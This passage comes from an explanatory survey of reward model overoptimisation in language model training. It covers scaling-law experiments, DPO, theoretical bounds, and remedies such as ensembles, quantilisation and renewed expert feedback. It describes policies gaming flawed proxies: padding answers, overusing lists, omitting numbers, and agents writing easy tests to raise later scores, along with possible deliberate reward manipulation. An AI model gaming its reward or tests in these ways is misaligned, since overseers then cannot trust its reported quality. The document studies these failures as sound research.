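Larger proxies were less prone to overoptimisation, with β falling smoothly and roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of parameters. In reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every size, so larger reward models did not make early progress much faster, but progress continued for longer.

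More data also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation, though the coefficients followed no clear formula. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons helped a lot, but training on the same 2,000 four times did not. Gao and colleagues were surprised that larger models did not pass this threshold with less data, and mention that other results at OpenAI contradicted this finding. They also found weak evidence that reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons resist optimisation equally well, regardless of their size or the amount of data used to train them.

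A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, since it was better to begin with. The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same, so the larger policy did not appear to find the proxy's flaws sooner. Two sizes of policy are too few to conclude that capability makes no difference.

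Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to reach a given gold reward and to overoptimise. Some of that divergence is unrelated to reward, because a policy can change its wording without affecting any score, and the KL divergence includes those changes. Plots of gold reward against proxy reward looked much more alike for the two methods, with reinforcement learning reaching a somewhat higher peak. A KL limit in nats that works for one method therefore can't be carried over to another.

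#### Why the gold reward falls

Gao and colleagues interpret α as reflecting the ordinary selection of errors, which makes the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy reward from the start. They attribute the decline due to β mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit. The policy then writes answers longer than any the raters compared, and at some point the extra length is only padding.

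The 2022 experiments leave out two problems. The gold model's labels were correct by definition, so the results exclude the effect of raters favouring flattery or confident prose, which would add to the harm in a real system. The policies were also too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately. Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold for policies that can, and models have become far more capable since.

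### Later results and other shapes

The same rise and fall in the gold score has occurred in many other settings. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports it for best-of-n sampling on reasoning tasks. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a policy trained against rubrics for medical questions, whose gold score came from a separate, harder set of medical questions. The proxy and gold scores rose together until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. By step 600 the proxy score had reached 72% and the gold score had fallen to about 28%. In a similar experiment with science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

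*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter policy against reward models that reason in words before they judge. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating by its own reward model rose from 1,808 to 1,972, on a scale like chess ratings, while its rating by the gold judge fell from 803 to 502. The gold ratings are noisy, and a comparison run's rating changed by 128 points in ten steps, so the exact size of the fall means little, but a fall of 300 points is hard to explain by noise alone.

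Optimising against a flawed reward model can also lower the true reward from the start, so developers cannot assume that light optimisation is safe. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two proxies on a small set of possible outputs. The first overrates poor outputs that the reference policy rarely gives. Under best-of-n sampling, the true reward rises to 0.68 and then falls towards 0.10 as n grows to 4,096, because the rare outputs are unlikely to be sampled and selected until n is large. The second proxy overrates an output that is already common, and the true reward falls from the start.

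Errors can also slow training without lowering final quality. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) considers a poor output whose proxy reward is above the policy's current average but below that of the best output. Maximising the proxy would still lead to the best output eventually, but the policy first shifts towards the poor output because it scores above average, and training can stall near it for a long time. The gold reward then looks flat, and the developer may blame the policy or the training algorithm when the reward model is the cause.

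### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that overoptimisation also occurs with DPO, even though DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. They trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, whose loss functions have different shapes. For each combination of model size and method, they tried seven strengths of the KL constraint. They used GPT-4's comparisons of the resulting summaries with human-written ones as the gold reward.

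With all three methods, the share of comparisons won rose with KL divergence and then fell. Policies with a large KL budget often performed best after a quarter of a single pass through the data, then got worse with further training. A developer who makes one full pass, as is common, may therefore end up with a worse policy than one who stops early.

Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. Their curve for best-of-n sampling, a quadratic in d, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a hump-shaped curve but can't determine its exact formula.

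The smallest model began to overoptimise almost immediately and moved furthest from its reference policy. The largest overoptimised less, and hardly at all when trained with IPO. IPO's loss is lowest at a fixed gap between the chosen and the rejected answer, whereas DPO's keeps falling as the gap widens. Smaller models also relied more on answer length. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a network with little capacity learns the simplest feature that separates good answers from bad and overuses it.

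A policy trained in this way is also an implicit reward model, so the researchers could check how often it ranked the better of two held-out answers higher. Among models of the same size, neither this accuracy nor the training loss had any visible relation to the quality of the summaries. Accuracy on comparisons, the usual measure of fidelity, therefore could not be used to detect over-optimisation.

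This happens because the loss depends only on the relative probabilities of answers that appear in the data, and the data contain a tiny fraction of all possible answers. For example, a prompt might have three possible answers that are equally likely under the reference policy. One rater preferred the first to the second, another preferred the second to the first, and nobody has judged the third. The loss is lowest when the first two are equally probable, whether the policy gives them 50% each or gives them 1% each and the unjudged answer 98%.

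Real datasets are less extreme, but training still lowers the probability of both chosen and rejected answers, which makes other answers more likely. In a small artificial task with a single comparison, Rafailov and colleagues found that a substantial share of the lost probability went to sequences that were not in the data. For the summaries, some fall in the probability of preferred answers accompanied better summaries, and only a larger fall accompanied worse ones. Reinforcement learning at least uses its reward model to score the policy's current answers, even if inaccurately, whereas DPO in its basic form does not use those answers at all.

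### How much optimisation a dataset can support

None of these results tells a developer how far to optimise with a given number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, offer an answer. They argue that with M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√( min(log M, K) )

The smaller of log M and K sets the limit. More optimisation therefore doesn't help when there is too little data to guide it, nor does more data when the policy isn't allowed to move far enough to use it.

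Their model is very simple. There is a large stock of possible responses, each with an independent gold reward from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Every response suits a given prompt with probability p, so p describes how far prompts overlap, and with it how well comparisons made for one prompt carry over to another. The policy sees the results of the M comparisons and then picks a response that suits the prompt. Its gain over a policy that knows nothing about the rewards can't exceed

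σ √( 2 min[ K, log(1 + 2pM) ] )

#### The proof in outline

The part about K rests on a general inequality, which says that a policy can raise the average of any quantity f by moving away from the reference policy only up to the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the reference average of e^f. Aouad and colleagues apply it to f = t(R − μ), where R is the gold reward, μ its average and t any positive number. For a normal distribution the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2, so

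gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

Since this holds for every t, one can pick the t that makes the right-hand side smallest, which is √(2K)/σ. The result is σ√(2K).

The second bound, which depends on M, comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the data contain no information about any others, so those can only be expected to be average. About 2pM of the compared responses suit the prompt. Even with their exact gold rewards, a policy could do no better than pick the one with the highest reward. The expected maximum of N independent normal variables grows only as σ√(2 log N), because the chance of an extreme value falls off steeply. The bound is therefore σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), where the 1 accounts for the option of choosing an average response.

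Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can come close to this upper bound. They pick about √(2M) responses, or 774 for 300,000 comparisons, and compare every pair. This gives a complete ranking, and the policy takes the highest-ranked response that suits the prompt, or the best of a random subset if the KL budget is too small for that. The policy has fewer responses to choose from than the upper bound allows, but the logarithm of √M is half the logarithm of M, so for large budgets the gain is lower by a factor of at most about √2.

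Noisy labels make little difference. If each label follows the Bradley–Terry model, the policy can rank the responses by the share of comparisons each one wins. Each response takes part in hundreds of comparisons, so labelling errors average out, and the loss due to noise tends to zero as the data grow.

#### What the bound implies

The table gives the bound, in standard deviations of gold reward, when K is large enough not to matter. It also gives the KL divergence at which the data become the limiting factor.

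| Comparisons | Bound, full overlap (p = 1) | Data become the limit at | Bound, 1% overlap (p = 0.01) | Data become the limit at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 3.8 | 7.1 nats | 2.3 | 2.6 nats |
| 6,000 | 4.3 | 9.4 nats | 3.1 | 4.8 nats |
| 60,000 | 4.8 | 11.7 nats | 3.8 | 7.1 nats |
| 300,000 | 5.2 | 13.3 nats | 4.2 | 8.7 nats |

When prompts overlap fully, 500 times as many comparisons raise the bound by only 37%. Doubling the data justifies about 0.7 nats more optimisation, whatever the starting point. Data matter more when prompts have little in common, because most comparisons then provide no information about any given prompt.

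Random error also has little effect on the bound, because the bound depends on the logarithm of the amount of data. Uniformly flipping 34% of the labels would require about nine times as much data to compensate. If noise simply reduced 300,000 comparisons to a ninth of that number, the bound with full overlap would fall from 5.2 to 4.7.

The theorem does not predict a decline in expected gold reward. In the proof, the proxy reward of a response is the best estimate of its gold reward given the comparisons, and a response that nobody has compared gets an average score. Maximising this proxy therefore never lowers the expected gold reward, and a KL budget above log(pM) brings no further gain. Aouad and colleagues warn that too large a budget risks overoptimisation. Their warning is sensible for real reward models, which often give high scores to unfamiliar answers, but it is based on experience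 with such models rather than on the proof.

#### The experiments

To test the law, the team used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold reward and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A small language model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chats, and the gold model compared them in pairs. The training sets ranged from 600 comparisons on two prompts to 300,000 on all 1,000. For each proxy, the researchers drew up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached at any n.

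For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, a straight line in √(log M), the predicted form, accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. A line in √M accounted for 80.3% and a line in M for 57.1%, so the gains clearly grow much more slowly than a power of M. A line in log M accounted for 99.0%, and ten proxies are too few to distinguish it from the predicted form. For the two larger proxies with clean labels, the predicted form fit better than log M by a small but statistically significant margin.

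The researchers repeated the test with labels drawn from the Bradley–Terry model, which changed 33.6% of them. The predicted form still accounted for 94.7% to 96.3% of the variation. With the smallest proxy, log M now fitted slightly better, though the difference could easily be chance. Aouad and colleagues suspect that it takes more data to see the pattern clearly when labels are noisy. The changed labels were mostly on close pairs, so the result is only weak evidence about careless raters who also get obvious pairs wrong.

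The fits test only the shape of the curve, since each line has a free slope and intercept. The curve's height doesn't match full overlap (p = 1). The best of 8,192 responses corresponds to about 8 nats, so with p = 1 the KL budget should have become the limit at around 1,500 comparisons, after which more data would not have helped. The gains continued to grow up to 300,000 comparisons. Under the theory, that requires an overlap of about 0.5% or less, and nobody has measured p for real prompts. Gold rewards for individual prompts were also not exactly normal. In the four prompts examined, they were skewed towards low values, which makes outstanding responses rarer than the theory assumes.

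The smooth curve also conflicts with the threshold of about 2,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues reported, because a sharp jump at that point would have made the curve fit poorly. Newer base models may need fewer comparisons before they learn anything useful from them, but neither experiment tested this.

Aouad and colleagues selected among responses from a fixed language model, or reweighted them to imitate the optimal policy under a KL penalty, without training a policy. Reinforcement learning can produce answers that would never appear among 8,192 samples, and reward models are least reliable on those answers. The evidence therefore supports the law better as a limit on what data can contribute than as a guide to how long a policy can safely be trained.

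No person judged any of the answers, either. A reward model with 70 billion parameters may make some of the same errors as smaller ones trained on similar text, which would make the proxies look more accurate than they are. Because the same model supplied both the labels and the final scores, the experiment could not detect a systematic error in the labels, however large. The theory also leaves out such errors. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) proposes a more direct check, in which several people rate the same outputs and a statistical model predicts how much human ratings would improve as a policy moves a short way towards higher proxy reward. The prediction covers only small moves away from the reference policy, and the sharpest declines in the gold-model experiments came after large ones.

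## Ways to limit overoptimisation

Gold reward usually rises before it falls, so developers can avoid most of the damage by stopping optimisation near the peak. They can also make the reward model harder to exploit, limit how much more common any output can become, or keep collecting judgements as the policy changes. Developers can combine these methods, though the evidence for some is much better than for others.

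### Stopping early and penalising KL

Developers save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, at regular intervals during training. Early stopping means keeping a checkpoint from before the true reward began to fall. A KL penalty has a similar effect without anyone picking a checkpoint, because the policy stops moving once a further step would increase the penalty by more than it increases the proxy reward.

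Gao and colleagues compared PPO runs with KL penalties of different strengths. A stronger penalty limited how far the policy moved and made the gold reward level off sooner, but did not change the gold reward at a given KL divergence. It also widened the gap between proxy and gold reward, so the team left the penalty out of their other reinforcement learning runs. PPO also has a built-in limit on how far the policy can move from its recent version, which indirectly slows its drift from the reference policy. This limit seemed to lead to less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty, but the researchers did not know why.

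Missing the best stopping point moderately loses little of the gain. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" fits a curve for best-of-n sampling on which stopping at half the ideal KL divergence keeps 91% of the largest possible gain, and going to twice the ideal keeps 83%, whatever the values of α and β. At four times the ideal, none of the gain remains. A developer who is unsure where the best point is should therefore stop early.

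A developer may not know the ideal amount of optimisation even to within a factor of four. The proxy reward keeps rising after the true reward peaks, so watching it does not show when to stop. The KL budget that Aouad and colleagues recommend depends on how much prompts overlap, which nobody has measured. Ye and Benton also found that the true reward can peak at quite different points in separate training runs, even on identical data.

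Finding the point where further optimisation starts to make answers worse takes many new human judgements. Suppose raters compare answers from a new checkpoint with answers from the previous one, and the new answers are slightly worse and win 45% of the time. With 100 comparisons, chance alone moves the observed share by about five points, so the decline is easy to miss. Telling 45% from 50% with reasonable confidence takes about 400 comparisons, and the developer needs a new set at every checkpoint. If the raters share the reward model's errors, they won't see a decline at all.

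A developer could skip the checks and make the penalty very strong, but this can make the policy perform worse. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) found that a policy trained against a single reward model needed a penalty weight of β = 0.2 to avoid overoptimisation, and its final gold reward was then considerably lower.

### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

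A KL penalty discourages useful changes along with harmful ones. It would be better to let the policy move freely where the reward model is reliable and hold it back elsewhere, which requires some sign of where the reward model is unreliable. One such sign is disagreement within an ensemble, a group of reward models trained for the same job. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining the scores r₁ to r_k from k models:

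mean score = (r₁ + … + r_k) / k

worst-case score = the smallest of r₁, …, r_k

variance-penalised score = mean − λ × variance of r₁, …, r_k

The worst-case and variance-penalised scores are pessimistic, since they are lower when the reward models disagree about an output. In the example below, three reward models score a sound answer and an off-topic one, and model 3 has a flaw that makes it score the off-topic answer too highly.

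| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalised (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, sound | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.19 |
| B, off-topic | 0.3 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.39 |

The mean ranks B first because of one faulty score, while both pessimistic scores rank A first. B's three scores differ from their mean by −1.2, −0.9 and 2.1, so their variance is 2.22 and the penalty lowers B's score by 1.11 points. If λ were below about 0.14, B would still rank first. The worst-case score doesn't require choosing λ, but it gives a good answer a low score if even one model underrates it.

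Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero point, which can distort these calculations. If model 1 scored every answer to this prompt five points lower, its score would always be the smallest, and the worst-case rule would ignore the other two models. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) corrected for this by adding a small term to the training loss, proportional to the square of the sum of the two scores in each pair. This pulls every model's scores towards the same zero. Ranking by mean score doesn't need the correction, because a constant shift in one model's scores changes every answer's mean by the same amount.

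#### Evidence from simulated labels

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with open models. A reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the gold reward, the proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and the policy had 1.4 billion. In some runs, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate careless raters. Each ensemble had five proxies, which started from the same pretrained network and were trained on the same data. They differed only in the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the examples.

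Under best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples and clean labels, all three ensemble scores gave a final gold reward about 30% higher than single reward models. With flipped labels, the gain was up to 70% or 75%, and the mean score still led to overoptimisation, but the pessimistic scores did not.

The ensembles worked less well under reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the pessimistic scores reduced overoptimisation but did not stop it. Adding a penalty with β = 0.01 stopped it without noticeably lowering the gold reward, whereas a single reward model needed a penalty weight twenty times as large. The disagreement within the ensemble also changed as the theory suggests. When a policy trained on the mean score with flipped labels, the variance between the models grew about 2.5 times during training, a sign that the policy was finding outputs that only some of them overrated.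 With the variance penalty, it grew by only about 20%.

Using more than four or five models added little. The method also takes fairly little compute, because the developer fine-tunes several copies of one network instead of pretraining a larger one. It still helped when the proxies were nearly as large as the policy.

#### Evidence from human labels

Eisenstein and colleagues at Google were less optimistic after testing ensembles on real human comparisons. They suspected that fine-tuned copies of one pretrained network would make the same mistakes, so they pretrained five networks from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each five times. This gave 25 reward models per task and size. On comparisons held out from the training data, the 25 models in each group were almost equally accurate. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4%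 accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

The reward models agreed much less when used to select the best answer. Two models with different pretraining gave their highest scores to different answers from the same set of 16 more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining agreed more often, but also tended to overrate the answers the others scored highest. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement, especially with a weak KL penalty.

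Ensembles of separately pretrained reward models worked best. With best-of-n sampling on summaries, a larger reward model scored the selected summary higher than an ordinary one 90% of the time for these ensembles, 87.3% for ensembles that shared their pretraining, and 85.3% for single models. In reinforcement learning, the larger model's scores fell most often for single models and least often for the separately pretrained ensembles. But the larger model was trained on the same comparisons as the others, and evaluation with PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on them, showed more overoptimisation.

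They then found changes in the policies' outputs that the ensembles had failed to prevent, because every model in the ensemble rewarded them. When they trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers containing lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the comparison data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries of news articles became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains less that can be wrong.

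Suppose a third answer in the example above is long and padded, and the three models score it 2.4, 2.5 and 2.6. It beats both A and B under all three rules, with almost no penalty for variance. Eisenstein and colleagues attribute such cases to how ensembles extrapolate. The models in an ensemble give different scores to outputs near the boundary between good and bad in the training data, but can give similar scores far from that data, where they all continue the same trend.

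The effect of shared errors is easy to calculate in the normal model, where a reward model whose errors have the same variance as the gold reward turns half of the gain in proxy reward into a gain in gold reward. If the errors of k such models have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

ρ + (1 − ρ)/k

times that of one model. Five models with independent errors cut it to a fifth, and 83% of the gain in proxy reward is then real. With ρ = 0.5, five models achieve only 62.5%, and even an unlimited number would achieve just 67%. Disagreement between the models can reveal only the part of the errors that they don't share.

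Coste and colleagues reached different conclusions from Eisenstein and colleagues partly because the two teams measured failure differently. In Coste and colleagues' simulated experiments, the gold model both supplied the labels and judged the result. If it favoured long answers, the proxies would learn to favour them too, and the policy's longer answers would count as an improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues examined the outputs directly and found habits that none of the scores had revealed. Ensembles therefore protect well against errors that come from chance in training, but poorly against errors that come from the data.

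Pessimism also has some theoretical support. Aouad and colleagues cite a proof by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward model can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds, if the comparisons cover the relevant outputs well enough. Eisenstein and colleagues object that such estimates account only for the limited number of comparisons, not for what the network did or didn't learn in pretraining.

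Running five reward models during training is also slower than running one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a single network with three final layers that each give a score. In reinforcement learning, training against this network reached a gold reward similar to training against three separate models. The three scores probably share even more errors than those of separate fine-tuned models, since they depend on the same internal features. The experiment could not show this because it used a gold model.

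### Averaging weights and other changes to the reward model

Another way to get one fast model out of several is to average their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If the networks started from the same pretrained network and stayed close together, their scores change almost linearly as one moves from one set of weights to another. The deviations of the individual networks from the average then cancel, and

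score from the averaged weights ≈ average of the separate scores

In weight averaging, the developer trains k reward models and averages their weights, so only one model has to run. *UMM-RM* (2025) reports that earlier work on this method made reward models more reliable on unfamiliar outputs. *UMM-RM* builds on related ideas by merging the specialised parts of a single network, because keeping them separate slows down scoring.

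Weight averaging approximates the mean of the networks' scores but discards their disagreement, which a pessimistic score needs. The mean was the score that led to overoptimisation when Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels. Weight averaging also requires networks that share their pretraining. Networks pretrained from different random starts store similar features in different weights, so averaging them would mix unrelated features. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the work of Ramé and colleagues on weight averaging covers only models with shared pretraining, whose errors are the most similar.

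Other researchers have tried to make a single reward model more robust. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes a way to refine the scores of an existing reward model. The method improved an already strong model with 8 billion parameters on difficult chat comparisons and on safety comparisons. These tests measure how well the model ranks fixed answers, which can be a poor guide to how a policy trained against it will turn out. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* reports four sets of runs in which a reward model with 1.8 billion parameters had the same accuracy, 82.8%, but the policies trained against it beat their starting versions in 70%, 63%, 19% and 1% of comparisons, as judged by a GPT model.

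Removing one known flaw also does not reliably limit overoptimisation. Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to DPO training. This changed the policy's quality at each KL divergence, but overoptimisation remained and may have worsened. The result fits Lamparth and colleagues' claim that correcting a single bias redirects optimisation pressure elsewhere.

### Quantilisation

Unlike these remedies, quantilisation offers a guarantee about errors that nobody anticipated, though it sacrifices some performance. Jessica Taylor proposed it in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. She was concerned about objectives that leave something out. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the idea, gives the example of a system built to make money on the stock market whose objective doesn't count the harm of a crash.

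A quantiliser ranks the reference policy's outputs by proxy reward, keeps the top outputs that together make up a fraction q of that policy's probability, and picks one at random in proportion to its probability under the policy. With q = 1%, a developer could draw 1,000 outputs from the reference policy, score them and choose at random among the best ten. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) defines the quantiliser so that outputs tied at the cut-off share the remaining probability in proportion to their frequency under the reference policy. For example, suppose q is 10%, outputs above the cut-off make up 6% of the reference policy's probability, and tied outputs make up another 10%. The quantiliser then picks an output above the cut-off 60% of the time and a tied one 40% of the time.

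No output becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. Let h(y) be the harm done by output y, which can be zero but not negative. Since the quantiliser's probability for each output is at most π_ref(y)/q, multiplying by h(y) and adding up over all outputs gives

expected harm under the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the reference policy

The proof holds however wrong the reward model is, and it doesn't require anyone to know what the harm is. If the reference policy gives a disastrous output once in a million times, a quantiliser with q = 1% gives one at most once in 10,000, even if the reward model scores every disaster above every good answer. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely to be safe, but a search for the most extreme apple might find the rotten one.

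Best-of-n sampling has the same kind of limit, since it makes no output more than n times as likely. Quantilisation has the highest expected proxy reward of any policy within the limit, because it raises the probability of the best-scoring outputs to the maximum before it includes any others. With normally distributed scores and a limit of 16, the quantiliser gains 1.97 standard deviations of proxy reward, compared with 1.77 for the best of 16 samples. Its KL divergence is also higher, at 2.77 nats compared with 1.84.

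The guarantee is only useful for rare harms. If the reference policy flatters users in 20% of its answers, the limit for q = 10% is 200%, which rules out nothing. The guarantee also weakens quickly over a series of actions. A system that quantilises each of ten steps separately with q = 10% can make a particular sequence of steps ten billion times as likely as it was under the reference policy, so the developer has to rank whole sequences instead, which is harder.

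Someone also has to know that the reference policy is safe. *Embedded Agency* leaves open where such a trusted distribution would come from. For a language model, the policy before reinforcement learning is a natural candidate, but confirming with 95% confidence that it causes disasters in fewer than one in a million outputs would take about three million outputs with no disasters. How to choose q is also unresolved. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which applies the idea to agents whose reward signal may be wrong, leaves open how an agent could set its own threshold as it learns.

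Limiting how often a system produces bad outputs also limits how often it produces good ones. If the reference policy finds a brilliant proof once in a million attempts, a quantiliser with q = 1% finds it at most once in 10,000. This is roughly why *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, doesn't expect general limits on optimisation to be worthwhile. Such limits restrict everything the system does, even where the reward is correct.

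The same report describes a narrower restriction, which limits how far ahead an agent is trained to optimise. Suppose an agent first writes tests for a program and then writes code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning can teach it to write easy tests, because easy tests raise its later score. With short-sighted training, the later score doesn't affect how the agent learns to write tests, and that step earns reward only if an overseer approves of the tests themselves. The report cites experiments by Farquhar and colleagues in which short-sighted training prevented language model agents from exploiting rewards over several steps. This method can't prevent an exploit that fits within one step, such as a flattering answer.

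### Renewing the feedback

The remedies so far all use a fixed set of judgements. A reward model becomes less reliable as the policy changes, so a more direct remedy is to collect on-policy data and retrain it. Ye and Benton tested this on their short stories and research plans, using written comments from the stronger model that stood in for a human expert.

In one procedure, researchers train the policy against a proxy until the expert's scores start to fall. They then pause training, update the proxy using the expert's written comments on fresh outputs, and resume. Claude Opus 4.1 was the expert for Qwen3-8B's stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for Haiku 4.5's research plans, and each proxy was a copy of the small model being trained. Training directly on the expert's scores raised them by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for research plans, but required roughly 100,000 expert judgements.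 The table shows how much of that gain each method recovered.

| Proxy | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Small model with the expert's instructions, never updated | 8% | 39% |
| Small model with rubrics based on the expert's comments | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Small model fine-tuned on a modest number of comments | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
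| Small model fine-tuned on many comments | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

The rubric method followed the procedure closely. After every 50 training steps, the researchers had the expert grade about 100 new outputs and rewrote the rubric if the scores had clearly dropped. Each rubric needed only ten of the expert's critiques, but the researchers used most of the roughly 3,000 expert samples in the story runs to detect overoptimisation and choose among candidate rubrics. Rewrites after the first helped little. For research plans, the rubrics were no better than the unchanged weak grader.

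Fine-tuning worked much better. The proxies learned to write out the expert's whole critique before giving a score. They were robust enough that the team updated them at fixed intervals of 250 to 800 steps instead of waiting for a decline. For stories, the smallest run began with 3,000 expert critiques and added 1,500 at each update, while the largest began with 20,000 and added 10,000. Starting with too few critiques made the proxy agree with the expert less than it had before any training.

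#### Comments compared with scores

Ye and Benton also trained a proxy to predict only the expert's numerical score, using as much data as in their largest run. Each update brought this proxy back into agreement with the expert, but the policy overoptimised against it again within 200 steps. The proxy that learned from full critiques had lasted 800 steps between updates.

A critique explains what is wrong with a story, while a score of 62 could be due to a dull plot or clumsy sentences. The comments may therefore explain the difference, and in support of this, proxies trained on the comments alone did as well as those trained on both comments and scores. But the score-only proxy also gave its score without first reasoning about the story, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the comments from the effect of the reasoning.

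#### Updating before the damage

The researchers checked for overoptimisation so often because they found it hard to reverse. Even after new comments, a rubric-based proxy usually agreed with the expert less on the changed policy's stories than on the original ones.

One alternative is to retrain the policy from scratch with the improved proxy. In the story setting, this recovered the whole gain when the proxy had gone through two or three rounds of feedback, but not when its feedback covered only the original policy's stories. Proxies from all the rounds agreed with the expert about equally well on stories close to the original policy's, but the later proxies agreed with it better on stories produced after several hundred steps of policy training. A test on the reference policy's outputs would not have shown this advantage.

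Ye and Benton tried to predict overoptimisation without running the training. For each prompt, they measured how well the proxy's scores correlated with the expert's across different answers. If the correlation is positive, shifting the policy slightly towards answers the proxy scores highly should raise the expert's score. The correlation helped in choosing between similar proxies, but predictions based on it were too optimistic, often showing a gain when the expert's score was falling. The researchers suggest that sudden failures, such as incoherent or endlessly long answers, caused these errors. Measuring the correlation properly also took around 1,000 expert samples. Having the expert comment on the outputs where the proxy was least consistent or disagreed most with the expert worked no better than choosing outputs at random.

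#### How far the result carries over

The experiments covered two tasks, with one or two runs per method. The researchers chose models as experts so that they could compare the small policy's training with a known maximum. Human experts would probably be less consistent and tire sooner. When Opus 4.1 graded the same story repeatedly, its scores varied by 4 to 5 points, but it could still supply thousands of detailed critiques in the same style. The policy and the expert also came from the same developer, which may have made the expert's taste easier to learn.

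Recovering 100% of the gain means that the expert rates the policy as highly as one trained directly on the expert's scores. If the expert overrates confident prose, renewed feedback will make the proxy reproduce that bias more accurately. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey of reward hacking that when a policy and its evaluator adapt to each other over several rounds, they often converge on shared blind spots instead of removing them. Checking for such blind spots requires a judge who took no part in the training.

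## Learning from the reactions of users

Where its terms allow, a company with millions of users can collect reactions to its current model's answers every day without hiring raters. These reactions come from the people the product is meant to serve and concern questions they actually asked. But users react for their own reasons, so a reward model that learns to predict their reactions may not learn how good the answers were.

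### What a product records

Some signals are explicit, such as a thumbs-up clicked to give an opinion. Others are implicit feedback, meaning behaviour that the developer interprets as a judgement although the user acted for another reason. Most signals have more than one reasonable interpretation.

| Signal | Usual reading | Another possible reading |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or heart | The answer was good | The user agreed with it, or was saying goodbye |
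| Thumbs-down | The answer was bad | The user disliked a true answer |
| Another message | The conversation is worth continuing | The answer left something out |
| Regenerating the answer | The first attempt failed | The user was curious about alternatives |
| Copying or sharing | The answer was useful | The answer contains the kind of text people paste, such as code |
| A correction in text | The answer was wrong in the way described | The user is mistaken, or wants something new |

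*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez et al., 2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users give explicit feedback such as a thumbs-up, and earlier work suggesting that frequent requests for it can make users less satisfied. Search engines learn from clicks on their results, but people seldom click on links in a chatbot's answers.

Chang and colleagues tested whether mouse movements and gaze could help predict which chatbot answer a user prefers. They paid 59 online workers to question chatbots about unfamiliar topics, while a website recorded their mouse movements and, through the webcam, their gaze about ten times a second. On 695 side-by-side comparisons, reward models that used only the text predicted the user's preference about 55% of the time. A model that also used the mouse and gaze data reached 64%. The mouse data helped more than the gaze data, partly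 because readers have to scroll through long answers. The 64% may be somewhat too high, because the researchers picked the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the data they later used to test the model.

A reward model that relies on readers' mouse movements can only score answers that somebody has already read, so it cannot score the new answers generated during reinforcement learning. Its predictions can still serve as labels for DPO. When Chang and colleagues used them this way, the answers of eight language models improved nearly three times as much as with labels from a text-only reward model.

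### Silence and selection

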